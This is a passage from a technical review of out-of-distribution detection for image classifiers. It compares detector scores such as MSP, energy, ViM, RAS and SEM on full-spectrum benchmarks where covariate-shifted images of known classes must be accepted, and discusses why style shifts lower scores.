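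An AUROC below 50%, the level of chance, means that the images to be rejected usually score higher than the images to be accepted. MSP's AUROC against the notMNIST letters fell from 88.8% to 32.5%. MNIST supplies only 22% of the accept side, so if both results come from the same network, the formula above gives an AUROC of about 17% for the USPS and SVHN digits alone. That would mean that when a letter is paired with one of these covariate-shifted digits, the network assigns higher confidence to the letter about five times out of six.

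Reversing the score wouldn't help. It would raise the 32.5% AUROC to 67.5% but lower the AUROC for ordinary MNIST digits from 88.8% to 11.2%. The next section explains why the letters score so high.

The drop is smaller on OBJECTS, where MSP scores 71.6%. Zhang and colleagues measured 88.0% for MSP in their standard test, using the same architecture and the same two near-OOD datasets. The two teams trained their networks separately, so the covariate-shifted images may not account for all of the difference.

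COVID is the benchmark closest to a real application, but it provides the weakest evidence. The classifier has to distinguish infected patients from uninfected ones, and the training set contains about equal numbers of each. All 375 covariate-shifted X-rays show infected patients, so the class frequencies change together with the hospital, and the benchmark doesn't test uninfected patients from another hospital. A classifier that labeled every unfamiliar-looking X-ray as infected would get all 375 right.

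The near-OOD group for COVID is questionable too. It includes CT images from a COVID-19 collection, and those of infected lungs arguably show a known class in an unfamiliar form. MSP had one of its worst results on these images, an AUROC of 11.3%. The energy score had an AUROC of 13.1% on them and 99.9% on MNIST digits. Yang and colleagues also published no standard results for COVID, so it's unclear how much of the failure comes from including X-rays from other hospitals and how much would occur without them.

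### The same test on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5. They kept the novel-class datasets and the 45,000 ordinary test images, and added three collections to the accept side:

- **ImageNet-C** has photographs with artificial damage, such as noise or blur. The benchmark uses 10,000 of them, drawn evenly from 15 types of damage at five strengths.
- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 images in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons, from 200 of the thousand classes.
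- **ImageNet-V2** has 10,000 new photographs from a later attempt to collect a test set in the same way as the original.

Covariate-shifted images make up 50,000 of the resulting 95,000. Zhang and colleagues found that most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give full-spectrum results for each novel-class dataset, and averaging these reproduces the published OpenOOD figures for MSP and GradNorm. The table compares those averages with the standard results of Zhang and colleagues, all for a ResNet-50 and in per cent AUROC:

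| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 | 57.5 | 89.6 | 73.9 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 56.6 | 89.5 | 73.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 46.0 | 74.3 | 67.0 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 52.5 | 92.7 | 80.1 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |

Every score falls, though less sharply than on DIGITS. Near-OOD images are again harder, and ViM loses almost 20 points on them. GradNorm trailed the three logit scores on near-OOD images in the standard test but leads all six scores in the full-spectrum test.

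An AUROC such as MSP's 60.8% is above chance only because nearly half of the images the detector should accept are ordinary photographs. By the weighting formula, MSP's AUROC on the covariate-shifted images alone is about 47%, where chance is 50%, so MSP can't tell a damaged or painted picture of a known class from a photograph of a similar new class.

Some training methods can reduce the fall. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest fall in the OpenOOD comparison, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best full-spectrum near-OOD result, 69.7%, came from training with AugMix, which mixes distorted versions of each image, and then using a post-hoc score called SHE. Without AugMix, SHE reached only 61.2%. On far-OOD images, SHE reached about 83% with or without AugMix.

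### A strong new detector under the full-spectrum rule

Guglielmo and Masana's own detector, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), shows that progress on the standard test can carry over only slightly to full-spectrum detection. RAS changes the feature vector h before the last layer turns it into logits. It first sorts each training image's features by size and averages the sorted lists to get a typical largest value, a typical second-largest value, and so on. For a new image, it replaces each feature with the typical value of the same rank. If the typical values are 6, 3 and 1, the features (2, 9, 4) become (1, 6, 3), which keeps their order but not their sizes. The detector's score is the energy score of the new logits.

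RAS has no settings to tune and hardly changes the classifier's accuracy (76.0% instead of 76.2% on ImageNet-1K). Averaged over the five novel-class datasets, it raised the energy score's AUROC from 84.0% to 86.6% in the standard test and from 66.7% to 70.3% in the full-spectrum test. RAS still scored 16 points lower in the full-spectrum test than in the standard one. GradNorm was three points behind RAS in the standard test but five points ahead of it in the full-spectrum test, at 75.2%. ASH, which sets most features to zero and scales up the rest, had the best full-spectrum average, at 76.3%.

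RAS's main advantage is that it works on newer architectures, where features can be negative and ASH fails badly. Guglielmo and Masana ran the full-spectrum test only on ResNets, so it is still unknown whether RAS keeps that advantage under covariate shift.

Their results on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of the benchmark, also show that a full-spectrum AUROC means little unless the mixture of accept-side images is known. RAS dropped from 89.5% to 63.6%, a fall of 26 points compared with 16 on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-R covers the same 200 classes, so all 30,000 of its images stay in the test, while the other accept-side collections shrink to about a fifth of their size. Paintings, cartoons and the like therefore make up about two-thirds of the accept side, compared with just under a third on ImageNet-1K. The networks also differ, but one would expect a larger fall from the change in mixture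 alone.

### Shifted images on both sides

OpenOOD adds paintings and damaged photographs only to the images a detector should accept. A detector that tends to reject paintings would lose points for each painted dog it rejected, but it could not gain points for rejecting a painted accordion because the benchmark includes no such images. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) object in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this makes it hard to separate the effects of semantic shift and covariate shift.

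ImageNet-X divides the thousand ImageNet classes into a known half and a new half, with closely related classes on opposite sides. For example, Dalmatians are a known class, while Great Pyrenees dogs are new. Each side has 25,000 ordinary photographs. ImageNet-FS-X adds images from ImageNet-V2, -R and -C, divided by the same class lists, which brings each side to about 50,000 images.

Noda and colleagues tested nine detectors based on CLIP, the image-and-caption model introduced earlier. CLIP can classify an image without any training on the dataset by picking the class name that fits it best. Some detectors use it in this "zero-shot" way, while others first learn better prompts from a few examples per class. Covariate shift lowered the AUROC of all nine by 3.7 to 7.3 points. The best detector, NegPrompt, fell from 81.0% to 75.1%, and MCM, essentially MSP for CLIP, fell from 74.3% to 68.8%.

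These losses are smaller than those in OpenOOD, but the model, the detectors and the design all differ, so we can't tell which change reduced them. The ranking of the nine methods hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.90). Noda and colleagues also conclude that learning from examples makes a detector more sensitive to covariate shift, but the evidence is thin. The average loss was 5.9 points for the methods that learned from examples and 5.3 for the zero-shot ones, and a zero-shot method had the largest single loss.

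The Wilds-FS-X benchmark uses photographs from wildlife cameras and satellites. Its novel classes are new animals and new types of building, and its covariate shift comes from new camera locations and later years. NegPrompt, the best method on ImageNet-FS-X, came last on the wildlife photographs with 57.6%. No method exceeded 56.5% on the satellite images.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and applies the same corruption to every image, known or new, as fog would affect everything a car's camera sees. On ImageNet, existing detectors that rely on statistics of the training data, such as Mahalanobis and ViM, fell to an AUROC of around 50%. The paper's detector, DART, keeps one running average of the features of apparently known images and another for apparently new ones, and scores each image by its distances to the two averages. It beat the existing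 detectors by at least 9.0 points on corrupted images and 5.1 on clean ones.

DART needs a stream of images in which new objects appear often enough to average, and in the main tests images of new objects made up half of every batch. The full-spectrum test is also harder in one respect, because it applies a single threshold to both ordinary and covariate-shifted images. DART's results therefore don't show that it would pass that test.

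### Accepting wrong answers

The full-spectrum rule counts an image as acceptable because of its class, even if the classifier gets that class wrong. Such errors are common on DIGITS, where SVHN supplies 26,032 of the 45,330 images on the accept side and networks trained only on MNIST classify its house numbers poorly. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018) reports accuracies of 28% to 35% on SVHN, even though its method generates difficult training images to help networks handle unfamiliar data. *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (2021) follows the same protocol, training on 10,000 MNIST images, and finds that ordinary training does worse than any of the specialised methods. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) notes that USPS is much easier because its digits closely resemble MNIST's.

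Yang and colleagues trained their digit network on all 60,000 MNIST images, so these accuracies are only a guide. If they roughly hold for that network, it misclassifies 17,000 to 19,000 house numbers, or about two in five of all the images that the detector should accept.

Estimating accuracy on the covariate-shifted images takes less guesswork for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues report that the ResNet-50 correctly labels 76.2% of the ordinary test images, but only 54.4% of all the images the detector should accept in the full-spectrum test, which include the covariate-shifted ones. Given the sizes of the two groups, its accuracy on the covariate-shifted images must be about 35%.

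A detector that gave a score of 1 to every correct answer from this classifier and 0 to everything else could reject every error. But its full-spectrum AUROC would be only 77%, counting ties as half a win, because the classifier gets 46% of the accept-side images wrong, and these would score 0, the same as the novel-class images. Its FPR95 would be 100%, since the cut-off would have to drop below 0 to accept 95% of the accept side. Another detector could do better on both metrics by giving high scores to thousands of misclassified accept-side images.

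The wildlife photographs are an extreme case. Zero-shot CLIP labels 7.6% of the known animals correctly at familiar camera locations and 14.7% at new ones. The best detector here, with an AUROC of 78.7%, is a zero-shot method, so even when it correctly accepts a known animal, the label is usually wrong. LoCoOp, which learns from examples, labels 43% to 45% of these images correctly but has a detection AUROC of only 65.5%. It's also odd to call the new locations a covariate shift for zero-shot CLIP, which never trained on the familiar ones, and its higher accuracy at the new locations suggests that they are no harder for it.

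*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reverses the rule because covariate shift can make the network's answers unreliable. It tests OpenOOD's post-hoc detectors on covariate-shifted images and gives them credit for flagging these images. A detector that does well on this test will tend to do badly on the full-spectrum test, and vice versa.

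Defenders of the full-spectrum rule reply that the errors should be fixed in the classifier. Zhang and colleagues separate deciding whether an image's class is on the list, which they call "the unique focus of OOD detection", from naming the class, which they consider fundamental to any classifier. On this view, a network that misreads house numbers needs better training, and the detector should not hide its errors by rejecting the images. The standard test makes the same division, since it also requires the detector to accept ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. Training with AugMix raised accuracy on the ImageNet accept side from 54.4% to 57.5%, and users would lose that gain if the detector rejected the additional correct answers.

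The two tasks are also separable in practice, at least on digits. SEM, a score that Yang and colleagues designed for their benchmarks, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 83.0% on DIGITS, and 88.5% after they fine-tuned the network for it. The network's features can evidently help detect that an image contains a digit even when the network would misclassify that digit.

This makes the rule a reasonable way to measure whether a detector recognises known classes, but a less convincing guide to handling the classifier's predictions. The ResNet-50 misclassifies almost two-thirds of the covariate-shifted ImageNet images, so a warning would usually be justified. Anyone using the full-spectrum rule with this classifier needs another safeguard against its errors, which the full-spectrum test doesn't check for.

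## Why standard detectors mistake new appearance for a new class

A score can be nearly perfect on a standard test while using almost no information about what an image shows. Yang and colleagues showed this on MNIST with a score built from the first layer of their network. Each channel of that layer is a small filter that responds to a simple pattern, such as an edge, at every position in the image. The score uses only the mean and standard deviation of each channel's responses. If a channel responds with 0, 0, 4 and 4 at four positions, both are 2, regardless of which position has which value. They measure how much of a pattern the image contains but not where it is, so they describe style, such as contrast and stroke thickness, and hardly any content.

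A probability model of these numbers, fitted to the training images, gives a high score to any image whose style is common in MNIST. Its mean near-OOD AUROC in the standard test was 99.78%, compared with 99.49% for energy, 96.06% for MSP and 95.85% for Mahalanobis. The test therefore can't distinguish a detector of new classes from a detector of new styles, although this result doesn't prove that the other three scores rely on style.

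Reliance on style would also explain why letters scored higher than house numbers in the full-spectrum test. A score that follows style ranks MNIST digits highest, the similar-looking letters next and the photographed house numbers lowest. That order is correct only if the detector doesn't also have to accept house numbers. Yang and colleagues give this explanation for the failure of MSP and energy.

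One of their results fits the explanation less well. A first-layer score of the same kind reached a near-OOD AUROC of 70.27% in the full-spectrum test. House numbers make up 57% of the images the detector should accept, so a score that ranked them all last could reach 43% at most. Their detector, SEM, subtracts the style score, so they may have reversed its sign in this experiment too.

The MNIST result may not carry over to larger datasets, because MNIST digits look so alike that pictures from almost any other source stand out. Some CIFAR-10 tests share this weakness. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that low-level image statistics are enough to tell CIFAR-10 pictures from noise, scenes or house numbers, and report that very simple baselines do reasonably well on existing tests. They recommend holding out one class of a dataset at a time instead. The known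 and new images then come from the same source, so there are far fewer differences in style for a style score to detect.

Yang and colleagues reported the first-layer control only for MNIST. They suggest that networks rely more on content when images are more complex, as in OBJECTS, so style may explain less of the detectors' behavior there.

### How an unfamiliar style lowers the score

Wang, Vaze and Han trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and traced both kinds of shift through it by recording the strongest activation at each of its four stages. Photographs from the other six classes produced much the same activations as the known classes in the early stages and different ones only later. House numbers produced very different activations in the early stages but more similar ones later.

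A score computed at the end of the network doesn't show where a difference arose. Wang, Vaze and Han observed that familiar images produce larger feature vectors, and they drew on a hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs don't activate the features that training images activate. Suppose the dog, wolf and horse classifier relies partly on fur texture. A pencil sketch of a dog and an accordion both lack that texture, so both would produce smaller features and lower logits, and the maximum logit and the energy score would drop.

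The measurements on ImageNet are consistent with this. The table sets the maximum logit's AUROC figures, given earlier, beside those of MSP and energy for the same four groups:

| Score | Corrupted photographs | Artistic renditions | New classes, easy | New classes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.6 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Maximum logit | 67.9 | 86.7 | 80.3 | 75.1 |
| Energy | 68.1 | 87.0 | 79.8 | 75.0 |

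Replacing MSP with energy adds 6.5 points on artistic renditions and 3.4 on corrupted photographs, but nothing on new classes. Wang, Vaze and Han see this as an advantage of scores that depend on feature size, because they want a detector to flag covariate shift as well. Under the full-spectrum rule, the same gains mean that the detector rejects more known objects.

### New classes without a new look

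Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, assembled new classes whose images look as much like those in ImageNet-1K as possible. They took the images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected the same way. They removed the known classes and every broader or narrower class, since a class like "frozen dessert" includes ice cream. They also removed all living things because the class hierarchy is unreliable for them. For example, it doesn't list cattle under "herbivore".

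This left 5,074 candidate classes, many of them still ambiguous. A viola looks like a violin, and nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. The researchers spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones and another six hours removing mislabelled images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It contains no animals or plants, so it can't test how detectors handle a new species.

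They compared this dataset with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles. They used a separate network, trained without ImageNet, to measure each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image. They then divided each dataset into 100 groups by distance, computed each group's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet photographs, and fitted a straight line to each dataset's results.

For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for the line's starting value was 85.0% to 87.4% for ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% for ImageNet-OOD. The score therefore detected known objects in a new style about ten points better than new objects at a similar distance. The intervals were also separate for ViM and for ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the energy score, but they overlapped for MSP.

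A starting value is an extrapolation to zero distance, but the lines for energy and ViM also stayed apart over the measured range. The distance measure is a bigger worry, because the separate network was trained with MoCo-v2, which teaches a network to ignore changes in colour and blur. The distances may therefore understate how different a cartoon looks, which could account for some of the ten points.

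Much milder changes can also affect a score. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, and its MSP stayed above that of 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images. Its energy score was higher than that of more than 99% of those images before the zoom and 83.7% afterwards. With ViM and ReAct, the share fell from more than 99% to about 61%. This is a single picture chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such drops happen.

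They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the detectors should perform at chance, with an AUROC of about 50%. They did so on ImageNet-OOD, which suggests that the dataset matches ImageNet-1K in low-level appearance. But they flagged blurred photographs as OOD and scored noisy ones as more in-distribution than ordinary photographs. They also tended to score the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R as more in-distribution, so the architecture's built-in response to image statistics can't explain why detectors on trained networks flag these images as OOD.

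The newer detectors' advantage over MSP nearly vanished on ImageNet-OOD. The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged over 13 networks. OpenImage-O is an older dataset whose new classes come from a different image source. In the last column, the detector had to accept ImageNet-R images and reject ImageNet-OOD images.

| Score | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
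|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |

ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but did slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD. The largest gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD by any of the eight newer detectors was 0.9 points, from a score that compares the direction of the feature vector with each class's weights. Among the images on which the detectors disagreed most with MSP, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that ViM gave low scores to those resembling textures, and ASH to those resembling text. Both tendencies help more on OpenImage-O, whose images look less like ImageNet's.

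Even the maximum logit's gain of 0.7 points on the standard test came from accepting more of the classifier's mistakes, not from recognising new objects. Its AUROC for separating correctly classified ImageNet photographs from new objects was 86.3%, slightly below MSP's 86.9%. For misclassified photographs, its AUROC was 61.8%, compared with 54.7% for MSP.

### Uncertainty and distance are not novelty

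These results could mean that the field needs cleaner tests and better formulas. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither would be enough. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A detector of new classes should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. Training teaches a classifier only what it needs to tell the known classes apart.
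3. Scores based on logits measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose.
4. Scores based on features measure how far an input lies from the training images in a space shaped by the known classes.
5. An input can be new without being uncertain or distant, and uncertain or distant without being new. Some errors will therefore remain however cleverly a formula combines the two.

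The experiments on uncertainty found high uncertainty on some images of known classes and high confidence on some images of new ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so uncertainty about which label to give is appropriate. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures. Across 14 networks and three novel-class datasets, MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5%.

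Their language example is less convincing. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, on sentence pairs based on image captions. FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%, and a detector that treated the two datasets exactly alike would score 95%. But the caption dataset, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and under the full-spectrum rule a detector should accept these pairs.

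To test distance-based detection, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that a classifier's training limits which new classes a detector can find. They conclude that some benchmarks include images that are practically undetectable while others are trivial, and that the choice of benchmark affects results more than the choice of detector.

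A detector may also give too little weight to useful features. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the main directions of variation that worked best for each novel-class dataset, which raised AUROC by more than ten points on average but required access to the novel images. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plant and animal photographs, so nobody could choose the best directions in advance for unknown objects.

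One study trained a linear classifier directly on the features of known and new images to estimate how much error no feature-based detector could avoid. It calls the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because the estimate covers only linear separation of last-layer features. A nonlinear detector, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better.

### Why the usual remedies fall short

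Hybrid scores such as ViM have the weaknesses of both logits and features. Li and colleagues found that hybrids helped on textures but did not consistently beat MSP or Mahalanobis on ImageNet-OOD. Larger models learn more varied features, which reduces the error only slowly. The linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect even with the largest model, a vision model pre-trained on internet-scale data.

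Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. It shows the classifier extra images from outside the known classes and penalises confident answers on them:

Loss = CE(f(x), y) + α · CE(f(x′), u)

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It compares the output f(x) for a training image x with the image's label y, and the output for an outlier x′ with the uniform distribution u over the known classes. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from other ImageNet classes. Detection improved on most novel-class datasets, though not on MNIST. But training the network to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images also reduced its accuracy on ordinary test images, and reduced it by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images of the known classes.

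The benefit for detection also shrinks on larger datasets. Wang, Vaze and Han found that outlier exposure raised MSP's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 93.4% to 98.6%. On ImageNet, using photographs of places as outliers raised the maximum logit's AUROC on easy new classes from 80.3% to 82.4%, but using general web photographs lowered it to 79.4%. They attribute the difference to how closely the outliers resemble the test images, and outliers with a close resemblance are hard to find for a dataset as varied as ImageNet.

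Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Modelling the inputs as well as the labels

Another remedy is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects a shortage of training data and disappears as the data grow, even though new classes still exist. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, add that the entropy of a prediction, a standard measure of its uncertainty, can't exceed log K for K classes. Averaging M networks raises a bound set by the most confident network by at most log M, or 1.61 for five networks. Slight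 and extreme shifts can therefore produce similar entropy values.

Five networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 images. Disagreement between the networks was not systematically higher for house numbers.

Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a system should also model which inputs are plausible. With training data D, they propose the joint distribution:

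p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · p(y | x, D)

An ordinary classifier supplies only the second factor, the probability of a label given the input. The first factor, p(x), would be low for an implausible input even when the classifier is confident about its label. In their experiment, weighting MSP by the true p(x) gave a much better ranking of which inputs to discard first. No working system would have the true p(x), so the experiment shows what a perfect density model could add, not what current ones do.

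Li and colleagues had already argued that even a perfect density model would not be the ideal detector. By Bayes' rule, whether x is new depends on how probable x is among new inputs relative to known ones, and p(x) covers only the known ones. In their one-dimensional example, known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new inputs follow an equally wide one centred on 2. The true density gives −2 and +2 the same score, although an input at +2 is far more likely to be new. Its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left of 0 gives smaller numbers higher scores and reaches 92.1%, the best possible in this example.

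A density model also wouldn't resolve how to treat a pencil sketch of a dog, because p(x), like the density definition of OOD data, would group the sketch with the accordion. Aldomà and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want a graded warning of covariate shift. Under the full-spectrum rule, the detector would have to separate out the part of that warning that comes from style.

### The case for an imperfect proxy

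The strongest reply to both papers is that a detector can be useful without measuring novelty directly, just as a thermometer can help find infections without detecting them. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that p(x) is often too hard to model for images and text, so practical systems use substitutes such as distances between features. Li and colleagues concede that extensive pre-training generally improves detection. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit's FPR95 fell from 80.4% with a ResNet-50 to 44.8% with the largest model. That is still too high for a safeguard that has to work alone, but it is a large improvement for a score criticized for not measuring novelty.

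MSP's AUROC of 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD also supports the reply, because differences in appearance can explain little of it. The classifier's confidence carries information about new classes, but how useful that information is depends on what changes besides the class.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, then measured the share of the classifier's correct answers it also rejected. MSP rejected 18% of correct answers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which may be acceptable if a person can review the rejected images. At the same threshold, it rejected 41.9% on artistic renditions and 53.6% on corrupted photographs. ViM rejected 22.2% on ordinary photographs, 68.8% on renditions and 85.3% on corrupted photographs.

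## Methods that try to score content and ignore appearance

A low score can come from an unfamiliar style as well as from an unfamiliar object. Yang and colleagues designed their detector, SEM, to measure the style separately and remove it from the score. Later methods change the training images, use language, or learn from the images a classifier receives after deployment.

### Subtracting style from the score

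SEM assumes that an image's features x have a content part xₛ and an appearance part xₙ, and that the two are independent:

p(x) = p(xₛ) · p(xₙ)

A detector of new classes needs only p(xₛ), but there is no reliable way to isolate the content features. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives a formula that doesn't require isolating them:

log p(xₛ) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

SEM is the right-hand side of the equation. Its first term uses the network's last-layer features, which mix content with appearance. Its second term uses the means and standard deviations of the first layer's responses. These same style measurements were enough to pass the standard test on MNIST.

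Each term needs a model of how common a set of features is among the training images. If there are more than 50 features, Yang and colleagues first reduce them to 50 with a variant of principal component analysis. The usual method keeps the directions in which the training images as a whole vary most, while theirs keeps the directions with the most variation within classes. This is an odd choice for a content score, since two dogs can differ in lighting and background as well as in shape. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of M bell curves:

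p(x) = Σₘ λₘ · N(x; αₘ, βₘ)

Here λₘ is the weight of bell curve m, αₘ its centre and βₘ its variance. The last-layer model has one bell curve per class, and the first-layer model has three in total.

Invented log-densities for three images show how the subtraction is meant to work:

| Image | log p(x) | log p(xₙ) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | −20 | −8 | −12 |
| Dog sketch | −32 | −19 | −13 |
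| Accordion photograph | −28 | −9 | −19 |

The last-layer density alone ranks the accordion above the sketched dog. SEM ranks both dogs above the accordion, and a cut-off of −15 separates the dogs from it.

The example works because the sketch's style lowers both densities by about the same amount, which isn't guaranteed in practice. The formula requires the appearance part of the last-layer features, but SEM subtracts a density of first-layer statistics, which come from a different space and a different model. Suppose the first layer responds more strongly to drawings, so that their log p(xₙ) is −30 instead of −19. The sketched dog's score rises to −2, but a sketched accordion with log p(x) = −38 also passes, because its score rises from −19 to −8. The same problem arises if the last layer has already discarded most of the style, because the subtraction then raises the scores of images that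 look unfamiliar.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Fish usually appear in water, and Long and colleagues found that new objects tend to come in new styles. Without independence, even if both densities are estimated perfectly, the difference between their logs is log p(xₛ | xₙ), the log-probability of the content given the style. This is sensible for familiar styles, but a classifier trained only on photographs has no data on which objects are common in pencil sketches.

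Yang and colleagues also fine-tune the network for ten epochs (passes through the training data) to make the first-layer density more sensitive to unfamiliar styles. They create synthetic images x′, for example by blending two training images, and add a second term to the usual classification loss:

Loss = −Σ log p(y | x) + Σ p(x′ₙ) − Σ p(xₙ)

Minimising this loss makes the first-layer statistics of the training images more compact and pushes those of the synthetic images away from them.

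### SEM's results

The comparison covers MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, which softens the softmax and slightly perturbs the input. The table shows SEM's full-spectrum results beside the best of those four, in per cent:

| Test | AUROC, SEM | AUROC, best other | FPR95, SEM | FPR95, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS, near | 88.5 | 69.8 | 39.8 | 86.8 |
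| DIGITS, far | 69.7 | 67.5 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| OBJECTS, near | 75.7 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 82.7 |
| OBJECTS, far | 78.4 | 74.4 | 89.9 | 77.0 |
| COVID, near | 97.2 | 80.0 | 8.4 | 69.7 |
| COVID, far | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.5 | 68.7 |

SEM did best where the new objects looked like the training images. It accepted only 10.9% of the notMNIST letters, while MSP accepted nearly all of them. On OBJECTS, its near-OOD AUROC was only about four points above MSP's 71.6%, and its far-OOD FPR95 was 13 points worse than ODIN's. It accepted 99.7% of the MNIST digits there. SEM raises the score of any image with an unusual style, and a white digit on a black background is very unusual in style compared with the CIFAR-10 images the network was trained on.

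The same bonus hurts SEM on the standard test, which has no covariate-shifted images to benefit from it. With MNIST as the training data, SEM had a lower AUROC than the energy score on all six novel-class datasets. On textures, SEM scored 77.3%, compared with 99.9% for energy, and accepted 91% of the images.

An ablation on DIGITS, which removes one ingredient at a time, suggests that the subtraction contributes less than the derivation implies:

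| Version | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer density alone | 87.3 | 60.8 |
| First-layer density alone | 70.3 | 72.6 |
| SEM without fine-tuning | 83.0 | 56.7 |
| SEM after extra classification training only | 86.6 | 64.6 |
| SEM | 88.5 | 69.7 |

Subtracting the style term adds only 1.2 points on near-OOD images, so nearly all of the performance there comes from the mixture model of the last-layer features. The subtraction helps more on far-OOD images, but the first-layer density alone does even better. Ordinary extra training accounts for 3.5 of the 5.4 points that fine-tuning adds on near-OOD images. If the competing detectors ran on the original network, part of SEM's lead comes from longer training. The researchers chose the number of bell curves based on results on this benchmark, and the three other combinations they tried scored between 84.5% and 86.2%.

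SEM needs no text, outlier collection or test data, and it adds little computing time. But its results are hard to compare with later methods, which mostly use other benchmarks. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the OpenOOD benchmarks because the original ones were small and missing from the official repository.

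### Changing the training images

Data augmentation makes the network less sensitive to style, rather than removing style from the score. It trains the network on altered versions of the training images with their labels unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation helps detectors in both the standard and the full-spectrum test.

The full-spectrum gains on ImageNet-1K are mostly on near-OOD images, as with AugMix and SHE earlier. Two other combinations listed by Lu and colleagues show a trade-off. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately altered network. With SHE, it reached 68.3% on near-OOD images but only 78.9% on far-OOD images, about four points less than SHE without augmentation. Training on photographs repainted in other styles raised GradNorm's near-OOD AUROC from 62.7% to 65.3% but lowered its far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 81.6%. A network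 that relies less on texture may lose a cue that helps identify many far-OOD images. Lu and colleagues picked these combinations because they led on at least one metric, so an average combination probably gains less.

Augmentation requires retraining but no examples of new classes. It trains the network to recognize a dog in a new style as a dog. Generated outliers complement this by training the network to flag a new object even when the setting is familiar.

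In *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) point out that the outliers generated by earlier methods were often too easy to detect. A detector trained on them might separate a gazelle from a bird but confuse it with a leopard, which shares its grassland background, or a deer, which shares its body shape. Their method, SONA, takes a training image, such as a photograph of a barn, and uses a diffusion model to turn the barn into something else. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text label.

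SONA adds a random amount of noise to the photograph and then removes it. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the label "barn" and once without a label. Where the two predictions differ most, the image content depends on the label. Where they differ least, the image shows background or other incidental detail. SONA then makes three adjustments:

- It steers the barn region away from "barn".
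- It steers the background region towards the original label, which helps to preserve it.
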